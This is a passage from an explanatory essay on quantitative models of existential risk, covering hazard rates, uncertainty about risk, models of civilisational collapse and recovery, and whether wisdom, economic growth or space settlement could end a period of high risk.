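| Tournament experts | Extinction | 6% by 2100 | 0.08% | 7.6% |
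| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.013% | 1.3% |
| 2026 panel, rapid AI progress | Death of over 10% of people | 15% by 2100 | 0.22% | 20% |

The 20% in the last row is for a much milder event, so it does not support the 20% from the conference. Thorstad also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who put the chance of civilisation collapsing this century at 50%, but a collapse need not be permanent.

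In the running example, humanity had a 25% chance of becoming secure and an invented 15% chance of going extinct each century. Replacing the 15% with the experts' 7.6% raises the chance of eventually becoming secure from 62.5% to 77%. Using the superforecasters' 1.3% instead raises it to 95%.

The conversion also assumes that humanity stays in danger for the whole century. Ord's estimate includes futures in which humanity reaches safety in, say, 2060 and faces little risk after that. If a quarter of civilisations became secure during the century, the annual risk to those still in danger would have to be about 0.22%, not 0.18%, for one in six of all civilisations to suffer a catastrophe. A chain with century-long steps avoids this problem, because the one-in-six estimate can be entered in the table directly.

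### Why the rate may not be constant

A constant annual rate makes 2030 as dangerous as 2090. The 2026 panel does not seem to expect this. Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These imply a risk of about 0.2% per year until 2050 and 0.1% after that. This is a substantial fall, although the pattern is only rough because the medians come from separate questions.

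Whether a risk recurs matters even more. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes a *state risk*, which lasts as long as a situation does, from a *step risk*, which humanity incurs once when it goes through a change. An asteroid impact is a state risk, because the total chance of one grows with every year spent without a defence. Some physicists worried that the first atomic test, in 1945, might ignite the atmosphere. This was a step risk, because it ended within moments of the explosion.

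Suppose that Ord's 10% for AI is entirely a step risk, which humanity faces only once, during this century, and that his other risks recur every century. Humanity then has a 57% chance of surviving five centuries. If the AI risk also recurs every century, the chance is 37%. Both assumptions are consistent with Ord's estimate for this century, which gives no reason to prefer either.

Reaching safety sooner reduces the total state risk, because humanity spends less time in danger, but it does not reduce any step risk along the way. If the only route to safety includes a step with a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of reaching security cannot exceed 90%, however quickly humanity moves. Rushing might also make the step more dangerous.

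Many risks have both a one-off part and a continuing part. The invention of nuclear weapons was a single change, but it left behind arsenals that have been dangerous ever since. Advanced AI might be similar, with a risk when people first deploy it and a continuing risk that someone later builds a hostile system. In a chain, the hazard rate should include the continuing risk, and the one-off risk should be attached to the move that triggers it. If 25% of civilisations attempt the change each century and a tenth of those fail, 22.5% reach security and 2.5% suffer a catastrophe as a result of the attempt.

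### When the rate itself is uncertain

All these calculations treat the risk as known. Suppose instead that the risk per century is constant but equally likely to be 1% or 40%. The expected risk in the first century is then 20.5%.

If humanity survives that century, the lower figure becomes more likely. Out of 200 civilisations, 100 at each level of risk, 99 low-risk and 60 high-risk ones survive. The chance that a survivor faces the low risk is therefore 99 in 159, or 62%. Its expected risk in the second century is 0.62 × 1% + 0.38 × 40%, or about 15.7%, which is almost five percentage points lower than in the first, although neither rate has changed.

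| Century | Chance that the risk is 40%, given survival so far | Expected risk that century | Chance of surviving to its end | The same, if the risk were a known 20.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 38% | 15.7% | 67% | 63% |
| 3 | 27% | 11.5% | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 12% | 5.6% | 51% | 32% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.4% | 46% | 10% |

The two survival columns are the same for the first century and then diverge. A known risk of 20.5% would destroy 90% of civilisations within ten centuries, while the uncertain risk would destroy just over half. Expected survival differs even more, at about four further centuries if the risk is a known 20.5% and about 50 if it is uncertain. Almost all of those 50 centuries come from the possibility that the risk is 1%.

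Treating an averaged estimate of the risk per century, *r*, as a known constant makes the risk compound too fast, as the commenter on *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* warned. The chance of surviving *t* centuries, (1 − *r*)^*t*, is a convex function of *r*, so averaging the chances of survival under different rates gives at least as high a result as using the average rate. The result is strictly higher if the rates differ and *t* is more than one.

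The size of the effect depends on how far apart the possible rates are. If they were 15% and 26%, the first century's risk would again be 20.5%, but the second century's would be 20.1%, and a modeller could safely ignore the difference. The estimates in the tournament and in Ord's book are much further apart.

How much survival teaches us about later risk also depends on whether the uncertainty is about something that lasts. Whether any pathogen could kill everyone is presumably a fixed fact about biology, so surviving a century of advanced biotechnology would be evidence about the next. But surviving until 2200 would be little evidence of whether the great powers will be hostile in 2300. If each century's risk were independently either 1% or 40%, with both equally likely, the expected risk would stay at 20.5% and a constant risk would be the correct assumption. New inventions also limit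 what we can learn from survival, because each is a new draw from Bostrom's urn.

The expected risk falls in this example because humanity learns which world it was probably in, although the fall can look like the end of a time of perils. No danger has gone away. To include this learning in a chain, the modeller can run it once for each possible rate and average the results. With a 25% chance of becoming secure each century, the chance of ending secure is 96% if the risk is 1% and 38% if it is 40%. The average is 67%, whereas a single run at the mean risk of 20.5% gives 55%.

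## Allowing for collapse and recovery

The running example omits disasters that wreck civilisation but leave survivors who can rebuild it. The encyclopedia entry *civilizational collapse* defines collapse as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world and for an extended period. Ord counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers. But a civilisation that recovers has to go through a second time of perils, and its odds of surviving may be worse than the first time.

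A fifth state can represent this. Suppose that 10% of perilous civilisations collapse each century, so that 45% stay in the perilous state instead of 55%. Each century, 10% of collapsed civilisations recover and 1% die out, so ten in eleven recover eventually. If a recovered civilisation has the same prospects as the first, the chance *p* of ending secure is given by:

*p* = 0.25 + 0.45*p* + 0.05*p* + 0.1 × (10/11)*p*

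This makes *p* about 61%, slightly below the 62.5% in the version without collapse. A collapsed civilisation's chance of reaching security is ten elevenths of *p*, so a collapse removes about 9% of the chance, while extinction removes all of it.

Suppose instead that a recovered civilisation has a 12.5% chance of becoming secure each century, rather than 25%, and that the other 12.5% is added to its chance of staying in danger. The chance of ending secure is then 44% for a recovered civilisation, 40% for one that has just collapsed, and 58% for humanity today. Today's figure is only three percentage points lower than before, but a collapse is now 31% as bad as extinction. Someone estimating humanity's overall odds could therefore almost leave collapse out of the model, but someone choosing which disasters to prevent would need to include it.

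### Seven states

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* sets out a more detailed chain for this purpose. Sasha Cooper published it and the later work on the same models under the name Arepo.

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity's descendants have died out |
| Survival | People struggle to stay alive in the years or decades after an extreme catastrophe |
| Preindustrial | Technology has fallen to a level from before the first industrial revolution |
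| Industrial | Technology resembles that of the first industrial revolution, and nobody can yet build weapons that would bring civilisation down |
| Perils | Such weapons are possible, and humanity has no independent settlements elsewhere |
| Multiplanetary | At least two self-sustaining settlements are far enough apart that some disasters could not strike both |
| Interstellar | Humanity has self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems, which counts as security |

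In the model, a civilisation can fall back to earlier stages as well as advance. It cannot skip the time of perils, because Arepo is more than 98% confident that any society able to settle another planet will first be able to destroy itself.

The cyclical model, the simplest version, gives every civilisation the same prospects at the same level of technology, however many have collapsed before it. The decay model adds a count of past collapses and lets the chance of reaching each milestone depend on that count. It is still a Markov chain, because "industrial after one collapse" and "industrial after two" are different states. The odds need not get worse straight away. The first civilisation to rebuild might do better than ours, because people who remember a catastrophe might be more careful with dangerous technology.

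How fast the odds of success fall from one civilisation to the next affects what is worth protecting. If they fall steeply because resources run out, humanity has only a few attempts, and it would do better to save resources for later civilisations than to help the next one recover quickly. A nuclear war that burned those resources would be worse than a pandemic that left them intact. If the odds hardly fall, humanity might have hundreds of attempts, and a mild but permanent harm, such as toxic metals building up in ecosystems, could lower the chance of success in every one.

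A third version divides the perils into a separate state for each year of technological progress. The risk can then change as technology advances, and a recession can set civilisation back a few years. Arepo gives a rough example in which the risk of a collapse is 0.2% per year. A depression that delayed progress by ten years would make a collapse before humanity settles another planet about two percentage points more likely. If a collapse cuts the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.4%. That loss is small compared with the loss from extinction, but depressions are much more common.

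*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) changes the cyclical model in two ways. It drops the survival state, because the researcher Luisa Rodriguez had concluded that humanity would almost certainly get through it. It also separates the current perils from all future ones, because a later civilisation would have to survive its own equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to get back to today's technology, and would have almost no fossil fuels.

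### What the calculators show

Arepo later built two calculators, one for the revised cyclical model and one that combines the other two versions. In both, Arepo assumes that nearly all of the future's value depends on becoming interstellar, and so measures a disaster's harm by how much it lowers the chance of getting there. Extinction lowers that chance to zero. In the simple calculator's worked example, humanity has a 0.52 chance today and would have a 0.23 chance from a preindustrial state. Falling to that state therefore lowers the chance by 0.29, which is 56% of the loss from extinction.

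The full calculator needs about 65 inputs, most of which set the shape of a few curves. One type of curve gives the annual chance of a move, such as extinction or settling another planet, as technology advances during the perils:

annual chance = *B* / (1 + *z*^(−*A*) × e^(−*z*)), where *z* = (*x* − *E*) / (*C* × *D*^*k*)

Here *x* is the number of years of progress so far. The chance is zero until year *E* and then rises towards a ceiling of *B*. *C* stretches the curve over time, and *A* sets its steepness. *k* is the number of past collapses. If *D* is 2, each collapse doubles the time the next civilisation needs to reach the same point on the curve. For some moves, the calculator adds a constant background risk. Once humanity has settled several planets, each new settlement lowers the risk by a fixed proportion.

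Arepo ran the full calculator with a pessimistic and an optimistic set of inputs. David Denkenberger, who co-founded an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, supplied a third set.

| | Simple calculator | Full, pessimistic | Full, Denkenberger | Full, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming interstellar from today | 52% | 38% | 62% | 70% |
| From a preindustrial state | 23% | 22% | 45% | 59% |
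| From an industrial state | 27% | 25% | 57% | 69% |
| From a multiplanetary state | 78% | 57% | 73% | 72% |
| Cost of falling to a preindustrial state, compared with extinction | 56% | 44% | 27% | 17% |
| Cost of falling to an industrial state, compared with extinction | 48% | 35% | 9% | 2% |

The last two rows use unrounded chances, so they can differ slightly from what the rounded figures above them would give.

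In the simple example, most of the damage from a collapse would remain even if humanity were guaranteed to rebuild. A civilisation that had regained dangerous technology would have a 28% chance of becoming interstellar, which is 24 percentage points below today's. A collapse to a preindustrial state would lower the chance by only another five points.

The loss from a disaster, as a share of the loss from extinction, is 1 minus the ratio of the chance of success after the disaster to the chance today. If people would recover easily and then do about as well as before, the two chances are nearly equal and the loss is small. If a collapse would probably lead to extinction in the end, the loss is close to that from extinction. Pessimism raises this share only if it lowers the chance of success after a collapse by a larger proportion than the chance today. Halving both chances leaves the share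 unchanged.

The difference could easily change someone's priorities. If a fall to a preindustrial state were five times as likely as extinction, it would account for about 2.2 times as much expected loss as extinction in the pessimistic scenario, but slightly less than extinction in the optimistic one.

Arepo also modelled some smaller events. A great-power war without nuclear weapons, treated as a delay to technological progress, is about 1.9% as bad as extinction in the pessimistic scenario and 0.15% as bad in the optimistic one. Preventing the Covid pandemic would have been worth 0.33% as much as preventing extinction in the pessimistic scenario and 0.016% as much in the optimistic one, although the published table mistakenly lists the latter as 0.16%.

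These percentages are far less precise than they look. Arepo says the inputs are guesses and nobody should take a single output too seriously, though the pessimistic set is closer to Arepo's own view. The simple calculator has a further problem: each probability must be an average over every future visit to a state, but the number of visits depends on the probabilities. The calculators are better for finding which assumptions people disagree about than for producing estimates. For example, Denkenberger's estimates and the optimistic scenario differ by only eight percentage points on humanity's chances today, but by fourteen on its chances from a preindustrial state.

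### Why a second attempt might be harder

Arepo expects worse odds after a collapse mainly because each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. Coal is destroyed when it is burned. Phosphorus, which every crop needs, survives use, but farming washes it into lakes and oceans, where it is very hard to recover. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* cites a rough estimate that phosphorus reserves would last between 260 and 1,390 years at current rates of use. If each civilisation spent 100 to 200 years in the perils, that would be enough for about one to fourteen civilisations.

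Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, turns this into a formula. Let *r* be the annual risk of a collapse during the perils and *N* the number of years that our civilisation needs to get through them. *Friction* is the factor by which each collapse multiplies that time. The *k*th civilisation then gets through its perils without a collapse with probability:

(1 − *r*)^(*N* × friction^(*k* − 1))

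If our period of perils lasts 120 years and began in 1945, about 40 years of it remained when Arepo wrote. The next civilisation would have to go through the full 120 years, multiplied by the friction. The following table applies the formula to three levels of risk.

| Annual risk of collapse | Our civilisation, 40 years left | Next one, friction 1.4 | Next one, friction 4 | Next one, friction 16 |
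|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 6% | 0.04% | Almost 0% |

At a risk of 0.1% and a friction of 16, a collapse lowers the chance of success from 96% to 15%, which makes it 84% as bad as extinction. Repeated collapses can do similar damage at much lower friction. With a friction of 1.4, the fifth civilisation would face the odds in the "friction 4" column and the ninth those in the "friction 16" column. The essay gives these as the fourth and fifth civilisations, which does not fit its formula.

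The highest estimate, 1.6% per year, comes from near misses in the Cold War. Arepo starts with Kennedy's lower estimate of a one in three chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The second event happened during the same crisis, when one of three officers aboard a Soviet submarine refused to fire a nuclear weapon. If each officer had a one in three chance of refusing, there was a 30% chance that none would. The third is a false alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report, and Arepo gives it a one in four chance of leading to war. The chance of avoiding war all three times is then 35%, which works out at a risk of 1.3% per year over 80 years. Arepo raises this to 1.6% to allow for other dangers. This is probably too high as a risk of collapse. Two of the three events belong to the same crisis, so the calculation may count some of the danger twice, and not every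 nuclear war would bring down civilisation everywhere.

The 84% figure also leaves out any attempts after the next one. At a friction of 16 this hardly matters, because a third attempt would have almost no chance of success. But with a risk of 0.3% and a friction of 1.4, the chance of success falls from 89% now to 60% on the next attempt, so a collapse seems to be 32% as bad as extinction. If survivors always rebuild, they get further attempts, with chances of 49%, 36%, 24% and so on. The chance that one of the attempts after a collapse succeeds is then 92%. Counting later attempts also raises today's chance of eventual success to 99%, so the collapse is only 7% as bad as extinction.

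So the answer depends heavily on how reliably people would rebuild. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* is optimistic, citing Rodriguez's finding that recovery is relatively likely after any catastrophe that leaves survivors. Rodriguez later came to think her published estimates were too optimistic, but did not replace them. Arepo quotes MacAskill as putting the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's resources and below 90% without easily accessible fossil fuels. Even at 90% each time, humanity would have only about a 59% chance of recovering from five collapses in a row.

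Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have also suggested that rebuilding could be as easy as it was the first time, or easier, because our civilisation has left so much refined material. Arepo thinks this would help only briefly, because much of the metal would corrode into thinly spread particles within about 500 years, and if each round of recycling lost 5% of what remained, about half would be gone after 13 rounds. This is a good reason to doubt that scrap could supply many successive civilisations, but it doesn't settle how much scrap would help the first one to rebuild.

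The friction values are the least well-supported numbers in the model. Arepo based them loosely on a comparison of how much energy different sources return per unit of energy spent obtaining them, and considers even their order of magnitude very hard to estimate. Friction may also affect the annual risk, which the formula holds constant. A commenter on *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* pointed out that scarcity might force a society to become more careful, but that nuclear weapons left over from the previous civilisation would make the next one more dangerous.

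### Ten simulated futures

A simulation from astrobiology also gives resources a central role. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) investigated how much of the time a civilisation is active, partly because astronomers can detect most signs of alien technology only while someone is producing them. They took ten futures for humanity from an earlier paper with the same main title (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024). Three of these societies are stable without growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, one alternates between growth and collapse, and four continue to grow.

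Each simulated civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year while its technology improves at a steady rate. It collapses when the stock runs out, or earlier if a random disaster strikes. A collapse destroys some of its technology and leaves the civilisation dormant for a set number of years, usually 20 to 100. It then restarts with a fraction of its original resources. Blanco and colleagues ran each future 200 times over 1,000 years, varying most of the inputs slightly, and measured the *duty cycle*, the share of time the civilisation still has resources.

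| Future | Average duty cycle | Average number of collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Age, an equal society with abundant resources | 1.00 | 0 |
| Out of Eden, coexistence with nature and machines | 1.00 | 0 |
| Transhumanism, a post-biological civilisation | 0.99 | None in about two-thirds of runs |
| Deus Ex Machina, aggressive technological expansion | 0.91 | About 1.5 |
| Ouroboros, repeated collapse and regrowth | 0.87 | About 2 |
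| Restoration, rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 0.57 | About 7.5 |
| Living with the Land, a low-impact society with scarce resources | 0.38 | About 6.6 |

The results follow quite directly from the inputs. The two futures with a perfect score cannot collapse because they use no resources and face no random disasters. Living with the Land starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 per year, so they last 240 years. After each collapse it waits 100 years and restarts with 60 units, enough for 24 years. Over 1,000 years this adds up to 384 active years, or 38%, which can be calculated without a simulation. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the values for collapse and recovery to fit each story rather than estimating them from evidence.

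They also varied four of the inputs one at a time in the seven futures that always collapse. The rate at which a civilisation uses resources and the share of them it recovers after a collapse usually mattered most. The exception was Sword of Damocles, a high-technology society with a 0.5% annual chance of disaster, where that chance mattered most. They suggest that using fewer resources may be at least as important for avoiding collapse as reducing existential hazards.

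That conclusion does not apply to existential risk, because extinction cannot happen in the simulation. The worst possible disaster has the same effect as running out of resources, and civilisation always restarts on schedule but can never become secure. Losing technology has almost no effect on the results, since technology does not influence resource use or the chance of disaster. The ranking also depends on the ranges tested. Resource use varied 25-fold, from 0.1 to 2.5 units per year, while the annual chance of disaster never exceeded 0.5%. A wider range for disasters could have ranked them first.

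A modeller can still use the idea that preparation changes what follows a collapse. Blanco and colleagues cite the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which stores over a million seed samples and could raise the share of resources that survives. In the running example, such preparation would raise the chance of recovery or improve the recovered civilisation's exit rate, while leaving the chance of a collapse unchanged.

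### What the recovery models leave out

Arepo's models track the number of collapses but not the time between them, although a longer gap could make recovery easier or harder. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* notes that a society rebuilding after 10,000 years might have a better start than one rebuilding after 500, because forests would have regrown and the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air, but most of the useful scrap would have corroded by then. The models also leave out any change in values after a collapse, so a civilisation that reached the stars under a cruel ideology would count as a complete success.

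These models include long-lasting world governments only through averages. A modeller who gives them a separate state, as the running example does with the oppressive order, also has to decide whether that state leads to the perilous state or to a collapse when it ends.

The calculators' largest omission is AI. Arepo expects AGI to lead quickly to extinction, to security, or to a world much like today's with a powerful new tool. The first two would happen soon after AGI's invention or not at all, but the calculators include no such one-off event. Arepo proposes fixing this by having two copies of every state, one for before AGI and one for after. Once humanity had survived the invention, AI would pose much less risk in any later time of perils, and the chance of jumping directly to security would be close to zero.

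This repair assumes that surviving AGI once is enough for long-run security, and Bernard's list of conditions gives several reasons to doubt that. In a reply to a comment on *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo raises another reason, specific to collapse. If civilisation collapsed and later reinvented AGI, it is unclear whether a good outcome the first time would make one more likely the second time.

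Arepo accepts that the argument about depletion is irrelevant if AGI arrives within little more than a decade and then either kills everyone or solves every other problem. Someone who is 90% sure of this should give the harm from a later collapse a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have. That harm could still matter a lot if collapse is much more likely than extinction in the remaining 10% of cases.

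## Whether wisdom, economic growth or space settlement would end it

In the running example, humanity has a 25% chance of becoming secure each century, but nothing supports that figure. Thorstad looks for support in *High risk, low reward*. People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Future technology will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why it would fall so far, since going from 20% to 0.01% per century means cutting the risk 2,000-fold. Thorstad considers greater wisdom, economic growth and space settlement as possible explanations. In the 2022 working paper, Thorstad concluded that humanity probably does not face a time of perils, but in the later paper says only that the arguments for one are inconclusive.

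Some readers thought Thorstad demanded too much evidence. Commenting on one of his forum posts, one argued that humanity's long survival makes it very unlikely that the risk was always high. If it is high now, it rose recently, and it could either stay high or fall again. The commenter compared this to a person whose risk of dying suddenly jumps, for example because of an infection, and who usually dies or recovers before long. Another commenter replied that if existential risk follows a rising trend, a slow cycle or a random walk, high risk now suggests high risk later. The first commenter accepted that such reasoning might justify 90% or even 99.9% confidence that there will be no short time of perils, but not near certainty. That range is too wide to settle whether the period will be short, so the answer depends on the mechanisms that might end it.

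### Wisdom

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Ord compares humanity to a very young person who will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity while growing up. These virtues would belong to the civilisation, so its institutions could become patient even if most people did not. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests more cautiously that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century.

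Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why humanity would become much wiser, or how much safer that would make it. He tries to fill in the details for two of Ord's virtues and finds the effects too small.

Political unity could lead governments to value safety more. A government that protects only its own citizens undervalues safety, because most of the people it would save live elsewhere. Thorstad says that many countries have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting all countries would make safety at most 20 times as important to whoever was in charge. Only India and China are that large. The United States has about 4%, which would make the factor 25, and the factor would be far higher for small countries. These factors measure how much more a government would care about the risk, and the risk itself might fall by more or less than that.

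Unity could also remove one source of the danger. In the discussion under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman argued that fear of being conquered or falling behind can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology, however rich they are. A united world would have no rivals to fear. But a world government strong enough to guarantee this might also become the oppressive order in the running example, so a modeller who counts on unity should probably raise the chance of that outcome too.

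The other virtue is patience. Some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and citizens' assemblies can do the same. Thorstad accepts that such reforms help, for example with climate policy, but doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

The best reply is that people have made very large reductions in risk before. A commenter on Thorstad's post pointed out that engineers routinely cut the failure rates of aircraft and rockets by more than 2,000-fold. The comparison is imperfect because engineers learn from crashes, while nobody could learn from an extinction. But it shows that a fall of this size can come from several smaller improvements, such as three independent ones that each cut the remaining risk 13-fold. Thorstad allows that several virtues together might end the danger, but notes that nobody has made the case in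 detail. Wisdom is therefore a reason to set the exit rate above zero, but it gives no way to estimate the rate.

### Growth

Economic growth might make people more cautious without making them wiser. Economists have proposed an "environmental Kuznets curve", in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises, then falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about buying more goods. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) applied this idea to existential risk. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils.

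In Aschenbrenner's model, the economy has two sectors. One produces consumption goods, and the other produces safety, which includes pollution control, secure laboratories and arms treaties. Workers in each sector make its products, and scientists make its workers more productive. The hazard rate depends on the total output of both:

hazard rate = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here *C* is consumption output, *H* is safety output and δ is a constant. A 1% rise in consumption raises the risk by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β%.

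Aschenbrenner's main simulation sets ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3. If both sectors double in size, the risk rises by 7% (a factor of 2^(0.4 − 0.3)). An economy that keeps the same share of its people working on safety therefore becomes more dangerous as it grows. To keep the risk constant while consumption doubles, safety output has to grow 2.5-fold.

Richer people are willing to make that shift because extra consumption matters less to them, while staying alive matters as much as ever. In the model, γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Doubling someone's consumption divides the benefit of another dollar by 2^γ. The simulation uses a γ of 1.5 and assumes that a year of life is now worth four times a year's consumption, for example $80,000 to someone who consumes $20,000. If that person's consumption rose 4-fold to $80,000, the value of a year of life would rise 10-fold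 to $800,000, so it would make sense to spend a larger share on safety. This holds even if people care little about the distant future, because they also want to survive themselves.

The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the sum of the hazard rates over all future time. This chance is above zero only if *X* is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero quickly enough. The values of ε, β and γ determine whether it does.

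| | If the share spent on safety never changes | If society chooses the best share |
|---|---|---|
| β greater than ε | Risk falls to zero | Risk falls to zero |
| ε somewhat greater than β, γ above 1 | Risk keeps rising | Risk falls to zero |
| ε somewhat greater than β, γ of 1 or less | Risk keeps rising | Risk levels off above zero, so catastrophe is certain eventually |
| ε much greater than β | Risk keeps rising | Catastrophe is certain eventually |

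The threshold for "much greater" depends on how productive research is. Aschenbrenner cites estimates that if the population grows by 1% per year, research raises output per worker by 0.5% to 2% per year in the long run. Suppose that the true figure is 0.5%, almost everyone works on safety and consumption per person stays constant. With the simulation's numbers, better safety technology lowers the risk by 0.15% per year while population growth raises it by 0.1%, so the risk can fall. If ε were 0.5 instead of 0.4, population growth would raise the risk by 0.2% per year, and no allocation could stop the risk from rising.

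Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably greater than β, because the economy and the risk both grew over the past century while the share of effort going to safety apparently did not fall. Studies of investment and work decisions mostly put γ above 1. But nobody has measured ε or β, and Aschenbrenner calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible".

In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% per year today. It rises for centuries, because growth at first adds danger faster than spending on safety reduces it, and then falls towards zero. The chance of surviving from today onwards is 19.3%, so the total remaining risk equals about 1,600 years at today's level. Doubling population growth to 2% for 30 years raises the chance of survival to 20.8%. The faster growth makes the next few centuries more dangerous, but people also get richer sooner and so turn to safety sooner.

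### Thorstad's objections and the later model

Thorstad argues that Aschenbrenner's model attributes existential risk to the wrong cause, consumption. Consumption drives climate change, but most pessimists worry more about engineered pandemics and AI, which become more dangerous as technology advances, however much people consume. Aschenbrenner's results might no longer hold if technology replaced consumption in the formula, because technology also helps to produce safety.

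Safety technology can also be dangerous. A system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one now might do more harm than good. Asteroids are a tiny part of total risk, but research on dangerous pathogens raises a similar problem, since the same experiments can help people design both vaccines and weapons.

Thorstad's other main objection is that real societies do not choose the best share. Each country pays the full cost of its own safety measures while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future people, so it will spend too little. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this and describes the curve as the best an impatient public could achieve, which is not a prediction of what any country will do.

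Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced the model with one in which technology drives the risk. They drop the safety sector. Technology, *A*, grows at a steady rate and determines how much society could consume. Society actually consumes a fraction *x* of that and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky products. With *a* and *b* as constants, the hazard rate becomes:

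hazard rate = δ × A^*a* × *x*^*b*

In the simulation, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the risk doubles. If they instead consume 71% of what they could, the risk stays the same and they still consume 41% more than before. This works because *b* is greater than *a*, so society could always reduce the risk by spending all its gains from new technology on safety. If *b* were smaller than *a*, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

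At first, people are too poor for any sacrifice to be worthwhile, so *x* is 1 and the risk rises with technology. Later they give up a growing share of their potential consumption, and the risk falls. As before, humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if γ is above 1.

The simulation starts in 1949 with technology growing at 2% per year. Annual risk is again about 0.1% today, and it peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs to make their graph clear, so the date of the peak is not a forecast. They believe the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the old one. It does resolve the complaint about consumption, but other problems remain.

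The risk falls very slowly, by 0.4% per year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Over 90% of the risk still to come lies after the peak, and by the model's equations it would be roughly 700 years before the risk fell to 1% per century. If *a* were 1.5 instead of 1, the risk would take about 350 years to halve.

A century from now, society would also be giving up about 60% of its potential consumption, although people would still be almost three times as rich as they are today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They consider this estimate much too low, since it leaves out regulation and measures that also serve other purposes. In their simulation it is best to spend nothing until the peak, so low spending now is not evidence against the model. It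 is unclear whether governments would ever agree to give up more than half of what their citizens could consume.

In their model, the outlook is much worse if countries act alone. If every government counted only 4% of the benefits of its safety measures, because 96% of the people it would protect live elsewhere, the risk would go on rising for about 120 years longer and the chance of surviving for ever would fall from 65% to about 1%. This is a serious problem for the growth argument, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusions. Unity also looks more important than Thorstad allows. He dismisses a twentyfold increase in concern for safety as far too little to end the danger, but in a society already growing richer, an increase of about that size could decide whether humanity survives.

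Both versions of the model also assume that enough spending can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that other formulas are possible. If even a small part of the risk did not respond to spending, humanity could still last a very long time, but not for ever. Thorstad said in a reply to a commenter that the result depends on safety research cutting the risk fast enough, which Aschenbrenner's model does not show.

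### Whether faster growth is safer

Faster growth reduces the total state risk, meaning the danger that comes from having a technology. In the 2024 simulation, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping growth permanently would make catastrophe certain, because humanity would face today's risk every year for ever.

The effect on step risks, which come from developing new technologies, is less clear. If an experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, the only way to reduce the risk is never to do it. The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there can be a limit to how fast growth should be if doing experiments faster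 raises the risk more than proportionally.

All these results are about speeding up technology as a whole. Speeding up only dangerous technologies, for example by making pathogens easier to engineer without improving vaccines, could lower the chance of survival.

### Space settlement

The case for space settlement is that people from one self-sufficient settlement could resettle another after a disaster, as Arepo's models assume. Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation must become spacefaring for this reason, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued that space settlement is humanity's only viable prospect for long-term survival.

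Space settlement gives less protection if the same disaster can reach every settlement. Suppose each settlement has a 15% risk per century, like the Earth in the running example, and survivors resettle any lost planets before the next century begins. If *s* is the chance of a disaster that destroys every settlement, and *q* is the chance that a local disaster otherwise destroys a given settlement, the risk of losing all *n* settlements is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*^*n*.

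| Number of settlements | No shared risk | 1% shared risk | 10% shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Five settlements make humanity about 2,000 times safer if they share no risk. If they share a 10% risk, the second settlement removes about a third of the total danger and the other three add almost no protection.

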